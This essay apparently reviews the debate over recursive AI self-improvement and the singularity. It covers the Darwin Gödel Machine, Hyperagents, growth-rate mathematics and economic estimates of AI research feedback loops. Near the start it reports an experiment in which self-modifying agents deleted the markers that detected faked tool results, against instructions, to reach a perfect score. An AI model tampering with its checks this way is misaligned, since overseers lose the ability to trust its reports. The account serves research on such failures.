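On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent for SWE-bench did about as well as a leading open-source agent that people had designed around the same model; that agent scored 51 per cent on the same tasks. The best agent's improvements were sensible, such as replacing a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

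The most informative comparison is with a version in which the starting agent made every change, so the design improved but the designer did not. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points that the full system gained on SWE-bench, though its progress soon tapered off. The other 11 points are the best estimate of what self-improvement added. They may be an overestimate, since a full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run of the reduced version cost about $10,000. Another sign that the agents became better at modifying agents is that 51 per cent of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent in the reduced version.

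A self-modifying program can also tamper with the checks on it. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in which the language model made up a tool's result instead of running the tool. They detected the fault using markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. One line of agents reduced the fault itself and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another removed the markers, against its instructions, and reached a perfect score after only two changes.

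### Skill at a task and skill at improving

Walsh had objected in 2016 that the singularity hypothesis confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. He was responding to Chalmers's remark that if we produce human-level AI by machine learning, we will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh saw no reason to expect this. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, had made machines much better at recognising speech and images, but people had improved deep learning with great effort and no help from those machines. He saw the same pattern in people, who find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

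In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied to Walsh that a superintelligent machine by definition surpasses people in every field, including AI research, so it could improve its successors up to whatever limits physics or theory impose. He still called Walsh's objection "probably the strongest" of the six in Walsh's paper, because nobody had shown that intelligence can be improved in this way.

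The reply is sound for a machine that already exceeds us at everything, but it doesn't explain how a less capable machine would reach that level, which is where Walsh's distinction matters most. His example is dated, though. Unlike a speech recogniser, current language models can write software, and AI systems are largely software.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this overlap between the task and self-improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's benchmark score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. Some high-scoring agents produced weak descendants, and some mediocre ones produced strong descendants. This supports Walsh even within coding, where doing the task and improving oneself ought to be most alike.

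Wang and colleagues' system judges an agent by its descendants' test results as well as its own. Suppose every agent takes 60 tests. One agent passes 30 and its only offspring passes 20, while another passes 24 and its only offspring passes 36. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to select the first agent as a parent, because its own score is higher. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the second would rank higher, because it and its offspring passed 60 of 120 tests, compared with 50 of 120 for the first pair. With this rule they found better agents for SWE-bench than earlier methods had, using 2.38 times less processor time.

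In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Walsh's distinction more directly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that decides what to improve is fixed. Their version puts that step in code the agent can edit, so both the part of the agent that does the task and the part that makes improvements can change. They ran it on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on writing the scoring formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot.

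The researchers then moved the resulting agents to a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part of each agent that makes improvements, the improver, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The original improver typically gained nothing. An improver that had developed on the other tasks gained 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when it started from the original task-doing part. Moving only the task-doing part gained 0.10. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the team had adapted by hand for the earlier tasks also gained nothing.

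The transferred improvers had acquired methods that are useful in any field, such as recording which changes had helped and storing notes on what to try next. Walsh was therefore right that doing a task and improving at it are different skills. But a search can also improve the second skill, and some of that skill carries over from one kind of work to another.

The original grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the 0.62 gain came from learning the format. In a longer trial, Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing for 200 rounds. Agents that started from scratch reached 0.61, and those with earlier experience reached 0.64, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience gave the system a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the highest level the system could reach. The team say that they have not yet established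 self-accelerating improvement.

### Whether the machine has to change itself

None of these systems altered its language model. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and the weights didn't change during these experiments. The same is generally true of the models that companies offer to the public. To get a better model, a company starts a new training run, and people decide when to do so and what to aim for. On this view, even a model that writes most of the code for its successor isn't improving itself, because it stays the same while its makers use it to build another model.

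The fixed model was a serious limit on the Darwin Gödel Machine. With a small OpenAI model, o3-mini, self-modification raised the Polyglot score to 30.7 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues put a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, into the unimproved starting agent, it scored 32 per cent, slightly more than all the self-modification had achieved with o3-mini. With the new model, the evolved agent scored only 1.3 points higher than the starting agent. The improvements carried over much better on SWE-bench, where they raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19 to 59.5 per cent. An agent that can write any program could in principle also rewrite the scripts that train its model, but the team left this for later because training is expensive.

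Good's argument, however, needs only a machine that can design its successor. Yampolskiy reached a similar view. He argued that after several rounds of recursive improvement, little of the original code would be left, and it would be hard to say what the "self" was. He suggested thinking of the system as trying to create a different system that better achieves the same goals. A model with fixed weights can do this if it can invent a better training method, write the code and check the results. The improvement then appears in the next model, which takes over the work.

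So the objection about weights draws attention to the people involved in the process, though it doesn't refute the premise. Yampolskiy called improvement by teams of people and machines "indirect", and doubted that it counted as self-improvement while the people stayed the same. If a model designs its successor but people have to choose the goal, judge the result and start the training run, the process is only partly automated. The share of this work that AI companies have handed to their models has been changing quickly.

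People have also long doubted that a machine can design something cleverer than itself. Yampolskiy presents this doubt as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of how it reached the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. But this only shows that a program's abilities, given unlimited time, include those of everything it can build. Speed and reliability are what matter in practice. In the SWE-bench experiment, two weeks of work produced a descendant that solved two and a half times as many tasks as the starting agent, which is an improvement even if the starting agent was "able" to solve the extra tasks all along.

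A mind may also be too complicated to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. Yampolskiy adds that a system might understand itself fully at first but lose that ability as it grows more complex. This would be a serious obstacle for a Gödel machine, which must reason about its own code. It would be less serious for a system that tests its changes, since a search can remove a flaw without first diagnosing it.

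A Gödel machine would change its goals only after proving that the change served the goals it already had. A system that instead selects its successors by benchmark score lacks this safeguard, so it will keep a successor that scores well while pursuing different goals.

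## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

A program that can redesign itself may still run out of improvements, as EURISKO did. The third premise of the singularity hypothesis rules this out by assuming that each gain makes the next one at least as easy to find. This assumption matters because small differences in how gains shrink or speed up lead to very different outcomes, as an arithmetical series can show.

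### One series, two conclusions

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument in 1985 for what Chalmers calls a "speed explosion". Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to four, the computers would in theory double in speed infinitely often within four years.

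Walsh uses the same kind of series to argue against a singularity. A machine could improve itself forever without passing a fixed ceiling. If it starts at level 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it will approach 200 but never reach it. Chalmers considers a similar case, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent. All the gains in that series, compounded, make the machine only about 21 per cent more intelligent than at the start.

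Solomonoff keeps the gains the same size and halves the time between them, while Walsh halves the gains. Neither proves that real machines will behave this way. Solomonoff tacitly assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, two years at the designers' original speed. If each doubling needed one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If the work doubled each time, it would cancel the designers' extra speed, and every doubling would take two years. If the work tripled, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress would slow down even though the designers kept getting faster.

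A machine could also become faster without becoming more intelligent. Walsh, adapting a remark of Vinge's, says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Chalmers agrees that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but thinks they would work well together. If every two years of design work produced a machine twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are near those limits.

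### The shapes of growth

One formula covers all these cases. Let I be the level of intelligence, and suppose it rises each year by c × I<sup>k</sup>. The constant c sets the speed at the start, and the exponent k determines how the speed changes as I grows. Growth is exponential if k is 1 and hyperbolic if k is above 1. If k is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the machine improves. Solomonoff's series corresponds to k = 2.

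The table starts every curve at level 1 with growth of 10 per cent a year and treats growth as continuous.

| k | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 9,990 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 43 | 612 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 23 | 69 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 13.7 | 19.4 (infinite at 20) |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 9.99 (infinite at 10) |

After one year, all five curves lie between 1.10 and 1.11, so early measurements are of very little use for telling which curve a system is on. A forecaster who picks the wrong curve can be wrong by centuries.

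The exponent doesn't determine how fast growth is, though. Exponential growth at 2 per cent a year is very slow. A loop with k = 0.9 is fading by definition, but if it begins by doubling every month, it still reaches a thousand times its starting level in a little over 14 months. Its falling growth rate would do little to reassure engineers who had to keep such a machine under control.

Walsh points out that the shape of the growth curve also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes a straight line, but hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite on a given date, still does so on the same date.

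### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

To support the later steps of Good's argument, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in design ability. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. People build a machine that is more intelligent than they are, by some ratio such as 1.1.
2. By the proportionality thesis, the best machine that this machine can design is better than the best that people can design by at least the same ratio.
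3. Its successor is therefore at least 1.1 times as intelligent as it is.
4. The same reasoning applies to the successor, and to every machine after it.

With a 10 per cent improvement per generation, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the human level. The thesis therefore only has to hold for one type of machine over enough generations.

The argument leaves open how long a generation takes. If every generation takes a year, the hundredfold rise takes 49 years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, the machines improve by only a fixed amount each year and the rise takes about a thousand years, although every successor is still 10 per cent better than its designer. Chalmers expects the generations to be short because the machines will run on hardware much faster than our brains.

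He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He defends the thesis briefly, arguing that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he cites Alan Turing, who was a relatively small amount better at design than an average person, but designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important.

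Thorstad finds two faults with this example. First, it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Critics can accept that the thesis held then and still doubt that it would hold through dozens of rounds of self-improvement. Second, the example equates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer.

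Chalmers had partly anticipated the second criticism. He showed that the argument works without any notion of general intelligence, provided that having more of some ability, such as programming, makes a system better at creating systems with still more of it. Thorstad replies that the Turing example fails on this reading too, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing's advantage over an average person was small. Thorstad is right about Turing. Today's AI systems would make a better example because they can write software, but they would still be evidence about only one stretch of the curve, so Thorstad's point about the single observation is more damaging.

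In his 2012 response to critics, Chalmers addressed an earlier objection about diminishing returns, from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain for each generation, which rules out such a series. That is correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would keep achieving the minimum. Chalmers called this the key issue, was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it, and admitted that he had no knockdown argument. It would surprise him if evolution had come close to the best possible mind. He also didn't expect machines to be confined to small steps from one design to the next, because an intelligent designer can spot a promising but quite different design and go straight to it.

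He also argued, without relying on the thesis, that speed and numbers might be enough even if better algorithms ran out. A system that could do in one second what hundreds of the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years would be far beyond us, whether or not it was more intelligent than they were.

Chalmers also passed on a parody that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone who has been taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and pupils' brains limit the gains anyway. AI design may well be different, since a designer can replace the whole machine, but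 the parody shows that Good's argument proves nothing without a premise about how much a better designer improves the next design.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

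Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise steeply after the crossover, the point from which the machine itself does most of the design work. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he concluded that a fast takeoff (minutes, hours or days) or a medium one (months or years) was likely, though he didn't exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* calls this one of the book's most controversial arguments and finds it unpersuasive.

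Bostrom gives an example of a machine that becomes infinitely intelligent in 18 months. In a passage Thorstad quotes, he supposes that a roughly constant human effort doubles the machine's capacity every 18 months before the machine contributes much to its own design. He says this is about what Moore's law and better software have achieved. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a machine twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to raise by one more unit. When the machine also supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence, its rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its intelligence, and the growth becomes hyperbolic.

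The figures in Thorstad's account of the example fit the quoted passage if time is counted from the moment when the machine supplies as much design effort as its human makers, whose own effort stays constant. If the machine's intelligence at that moment is 1, its intelligence after t months is 2<sup>t/18</sup> / (2 − 2<sup>t/18</sup>). This equals 2 after 7.5 months and 1,000 just before month 18, when the denominator reaches zero. The arithmetic is sound, so the example's plausibility depends on its assumption about recalcitrance.

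*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) analyses growth under less favourable assumptions. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, in the long run intelligence grows by only a fixed amount each year. The table applies these alternatives to Bostrom's example, with the same initial growth rate in each row.

| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
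|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

In every row, the machine helps to improve itself, and its design effort grows with its intelligence. The rows differ only in how difficult the next step is.

Benthall then argued that recalcitrance would in fact rise, using prediction as a test case because so much of intelligence depends on it. A system that predicts by updating probabilities on evidence can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its initial assumptions by thought alone, since by definition they contain whatever it hasn't learned from data. Further improvement requires better hardware or more data, and both come from outside the system. The argument establishes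 that self-modification alone has a limit. It doesn't include an estimate of how far current systems are below that limit, so it doesn't rule out a long run of rapid gains before they reach it. Benthall concedes that the argument is not decisive.

Thorstad examined Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low, several of which describe plausible improvements. The first computer emulation of a human brain would probably be wasteful, so engineers could quickly make it run faster. An AI trained on a small database could learn more from the whole Library of Congress. Engineers could also run the same AI on more or better hardware. Thorstad accepted each of these improvements but saw no reason why further improvements of the same size should keep coming. An AI can gain from first reading the Library of Congress only once, and humanity already has those books but has not become superintelligent.

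Bostrom also suggested that one software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, or that progress might speed up once a system could apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad objects that these suggestions restate the hypothesis without adding evidence for it. The appeal to Moore's law is weaker, because more transistors have not brought proportionally more intelligence, and chip makers kept up the pace only by greatly increasing their research effort. The record therefore doesn't show that recalcitrance was falling, and it may have been rising.

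These criticisms remove the support for Bostrom's 18-month curve, but they don't show that the loop would fade quickly. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer recent sceptics partly by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The fast but fading loop with k = 0.9 illustrates why the two could be similarly worrying, since the people in charge would have about a year to react whether or not the growth could continue for ever.

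### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Bostrom gave no units for optimisation power or recalcitrance, so nobody could measure either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate the problem in quantities that AI companies could in principle measure. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level of capability. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has since fallen by a factor of 700.

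Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. The basic model has three:

- p is the effect of past progress on new progress. It is the percentage change in the yearly improvement to algorithms when algorithmic efficiency is already 1 per cent higher.
- q is the effect of AI capabilities on new progress. It is the percentage change in the yearly improvement when the AI systems that help with research are 1 per cent more capable.
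- r is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities.

Suppose that efficiency rises by 1 per cent. New progress changes by p per cent because researchers now start from better algorithms. Capabilities also rise by r per cent, and this raises new progress by a further q × r per cent. The total effect is p + q × r per cent. The growth rate is new progress divided by the current level of efficiency, which has itself gone up by 1 per cent. The growth rate therefore rises only if

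p + q × r > 1.

This is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Growth is exponential if the total is exactly 1 and fades if it is less than 1. The total plays the same role as the exponent k in the growth formula, but it has components that researchers could try to measure.

If p is 1, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms researchers start with doubles the improvement they make each year, so the percentage gain stays the same. In most industries, p has been well below 1. At such values, the percentage gain shrinks as algorithms improve, unless the loop through AI capabilities offsets the decline.

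The figures below are invented to show how this works. The two loops differ only in how much better AI speeds up research.

| | Fading loop | Accelerating loop |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| q | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| r | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| p + q × r | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| First doubling of efficiency | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 9.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 1.8 months |
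| All ten doublings | 30 years | 4.7 years |

If the elasticities in the accelerating loop never changed, efficiency would become infinite after about 64 months. In the fading loop, efficiency would keep rising forever, but each doubling would take 23 per cent longer than the last. Using a rough calculation from the available data, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the real loop is still below the threshold but getting stronger.

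The condition also deals with part of Walsh's complaint about scales. If we switch to a capability scale on which every percentage gain is twice as large, r doubles, q halves, and their product stays the same. Researchers can therefore disagree about how to score an AI system's capabilities and still agree on whether the loop accelerates.

### Why full automation is not enough

The condition is the same whether people or machines do the research, so progress need not run away once AI systems can do all the work of AI research. Many people assume that it must, and Cunningham and colleagues give Good's "unquestionably" as an example. If a company replaced every researcher with an AI system that did the same work at the same cost, and the elasticities stayed at the fading loop's values, each doubling would still take 23 per cent longer than the one before.

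Automation could still have a very large one-time effect. If it made research ten times faster overnight, the fading loop would complete its ten doublings in three years instead of thirty. Efficiency would rise about a thousandfold, while the doubling time would grow from just over one month to nearly eight. People living through those years might reasonably call them an explosion, even though the loop never met the condition.

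Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't strictly require full automation. Its definition holds the number of human researchers fixed, but that number can be above zero. If better AI made a constant staff productive enough, progress could accelerate while people still did part of the work.

The link from capabilities to new progress is the hardest to estimate, partly because nobody knows how much many AI researchers working at once would add. Kirk-Giannini discussed this with a critic who commented on the announcement of *Rebooting the Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. A company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, but every copy would be as good as Ava, so twice as many copies should do about twice as much research. The critic agreed about the first few copies, but thought that a company staffed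 entirely by Avas would share her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". The two views are compatible if extra copies add a lot at first and less later. A loop could then speed up at first and fade later, even if the quality of the AI stayed the same.

Cunningham and colleagues expect changes like this because elasticities needn't stay constant. They call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, it can reduce the total computing power needed by at most half. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's speed-up of one routine barely shortened the training of Gemini. A spurt also ends when an algorithm nears a natural limit. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

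Other loops could push in the opposite direction. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power and data, and these raise capabilities again. In the fading example, past progress leaves a shortfall of 0.6, and the loop through algorithms supplies 0.3. Loops through the economy could supply the other 0.3, and anything more would make progress accelerate instead of fade. But these loops are slower, because a company must first sell something and then buy or build the equipment.

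Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while most other abilities lagged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so broad capabilities might not accelerate with it, for example if they depended on data that better algorithms couldn't replace. Chalmers allowed for the same possibility in 2010. An explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in science or diplomacy only if those abilities, or the ability to build systems that have them, rose along with it.

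## Evidence that improvements become harder to find

Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends partly on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, which economists have measured in several industries. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. In nearly every case they examined, maintaining the same percentage rate of improvement took more and more research.

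### Chips, drugs and crops

Bloom and colleagues treated a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage growth per researcher. For each industry, they chose a measure of progress with a long record, such as the number of transistors on a chip or maize yield per acre. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay wouldn't be counted as more research.

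Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the end each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

Thorstad adds figures from two other fields. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. These figures probably exaggerate how quickly ideas became harder to find, because regulators also became stricter over those decades. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

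The eighteen-fold fall is modest when measured per doubling. Chip makers doubled the transistor count between 21 and 22 times in those 43 years, multiplying it by about three million. On average, each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

Counting transistors also misses other results of chip research, such as lower power use, so research productivity may have fallen less than estimated. The method cannot separate the effect of harder problems from that of wasteful duplication among a growing number of researchers. The most important limitation for the singularity hypothesis is that Bloom and colleagues could study only human researchers, who had the same kind of brain in 2014 as in 1971. The hypothesis is about what happens when the researchers improve too.

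### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a reason to expect diminishing returns in AI in particular. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster computers alone would not bring about a singularity by 2045, the date Kurzweil had predicted. It would also take software as capable as a human mind, and they thought writing that software required a detailed scientific understanding of how people think. They argued that progress in understanding a natural system such as the brain slows as scientists go deeper, because they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen called this effect the complexity brake.

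Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had overestimated how complicated the brain's design is. He calculated that the human genome, which contains the instructions for building a brain, could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of them relevant to the brain. The brain looks far more complex because it repeats the same patterns a huge number of times. He also argued that engineers can reproduce what an organ does without modelling every part of every cell.

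The genome argument roughly limits how long the design is, but gives little indication of how hard it is to find. The 3SUM algorithm fits into a paper, yet experts failed to find it for decades. Kurzweil's point about engineering has held up better. Developers built today's language models by training them on huge amounts of text, without a detailed theory of human cognition, so the obstacle Allen described did not stop them.

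In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) suggests that Allen's brake could still apply to AI systems themselves as they become more complicated. He expects AI coding assistants to bring at least a year of rapid progress, because they make the technical problems of training larger models much easier to solve, but he doesn't think that self-improvement will lead to a fast takeoff.

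### Harder problems and better researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are warier and live deeper. He grants that machines would cope much better with one cause of the decline in human research, the growing stock of knowledge that each researcher has to learn. But he argues that easy discoveries run out because of the problems themselves, not the agents who work on them, so more capable machines would still find fewer easy discoveries left. Even a small decline becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

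Yudkowsky had answered this kind of argument in 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He objected that the history of technology shows what happens when problems get harder and researchers' minds stay the same, whereas in an intelligence explosion the minds would change too. He asked readers to imagine chip designers who think a million times faster than we do, so that a year of thought takes them about 31 seconds. He thought it would be strange to expect them to still need the usual year and a half of calendar time to produce the next generation of chips.

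Yudkowsky turned to evolution for evidence about minds that did change. Human brains are roughly four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he saw no sign that successive gains in our ancestors' intelligence had required more and more natural selection. This evidence is weaker than his first point because fossils reveal a brain's size but very little about what it could do, and because natural selection doesn't work through a problem as an engineer does.

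Thorstad and Yudkowsky can both be right, because they are talking about different quantities. Thorstad notes that his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, and he doesn't deny that machines could supply more research. Whether the loop speeds up depends on which grows faster, the difficulty of the problems or the supply of research.

Suppose the chip designers had been programs, and every doubling of the transistor count had let the industry run twice as many of them. On the chip figures, each doubling would have needed 14 per cent more work but had twice as many workers, so it would have taken 57 per cent as long as the one before. The best-known example of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with an explosion. This calculation is generous, since it assumes that twice as many programs do twice as much useful research and that nobody has to wait for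 a factory. But a fall in research productivity can't by itself refute the premise that each gain makes the next at least as easy. The premise is false for chips if the group of researchers is fixed, but it could still be true if the researchers multiply or improve with every gain.

### Returns to AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems that could carry out the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the new model. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many of these systems on the same hardware. The next doubling comes sooner if it requires less than twice as much research as the last one.

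They summarise the difficulty of further progress in one number, the return to software research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The loop speeds up if the return is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In a companion paper of the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put the return between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2.

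The table converts these figures into work and time, on the assumption that twice the efficiency always supplies twice the research effort.

| Return to research | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.9 times |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.6 times |
| About 5 (chips, 1971–2014) | 1.14 times | 0.57 times |

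The tenth doubling would take about a third as long as the first at the central estimate, but the loop would stall after a few doublings at the low end. This range is too wide to establish whether an explosion would happen, but it shows that one is possible even if improvements keep getting harder to find, as they do in every row.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson for the conclusion that past progress in AI software has not been enough to make further progress accelerate. This is consistent with a return of 1.2, because with a fixed human staff each doubling would still take 1.8 times as long as the last. Doublings could come faster and faster only if better software also supplied more researchers.

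Later estimates differ mostly in how much extra researchers would speed up progress. According to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are less optimistic. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely, but how much less depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

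### The 15 per cent threshold

Eth and Davidson asked what would happen once AI could do all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI.

The ECI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Developers don't test every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks become too easy to distinguish new models. Epoch therefore estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Ramez Naam (2026) quotes Epoch's rule of thumb that a five-point increase corresponds to roughly a doubling in the length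 of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person.

Cunningham and colleagues' calculation works like this:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year.
2. Research effort, which includes both staff and the computing power used for experiments, has also been roughly tripling every year. The return to research is therefore about 1, so each tripling of efficiency takes three times as much effort as the one before.
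3. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven ECI points.
4. To sustain the loop without any other growth in inputs, those seven points must themselves triple the research effort.

This requires each point to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent (a continuous rate, which is nearer 17 per cent when compounded point by point). For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

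To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 together with the coding tool Claude Code. Nobody then had conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the seven points that come from tripling efficiency would less than double the research effort, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

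Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineers' work is also only part of research, so a fourfold gain in their tasks would raise research output by less than that. For both reasons, the real loop is weaker than calculated.

But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero and averaged 9 per cent, the latest gain would be about 17 per cent, roughly at the threshold. The current gain could therefore have reached the threshold even though the average is below it, but this calculation doesn't show that it has, since the fourfold figure is probably inflated.

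The result also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate for the main stage of training. They also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who puts growth at tenfold a year for all stages combined. The table applies their formula to both rates and to two lower productivity figures, the ends of the range from a METR survey of technical workers. A strength of 1 or more means progress accelerates.

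| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Loop strength if efficiency triples yearly | Loop strength if efficiency grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 times | 2.1% | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Plausible inputs therefore give anything from a loop seven times too weak to accelerate to one that is already accelerating. Research effort may also have grown faster than the formula assumes. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If companies now put in far more effort for the same progress, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

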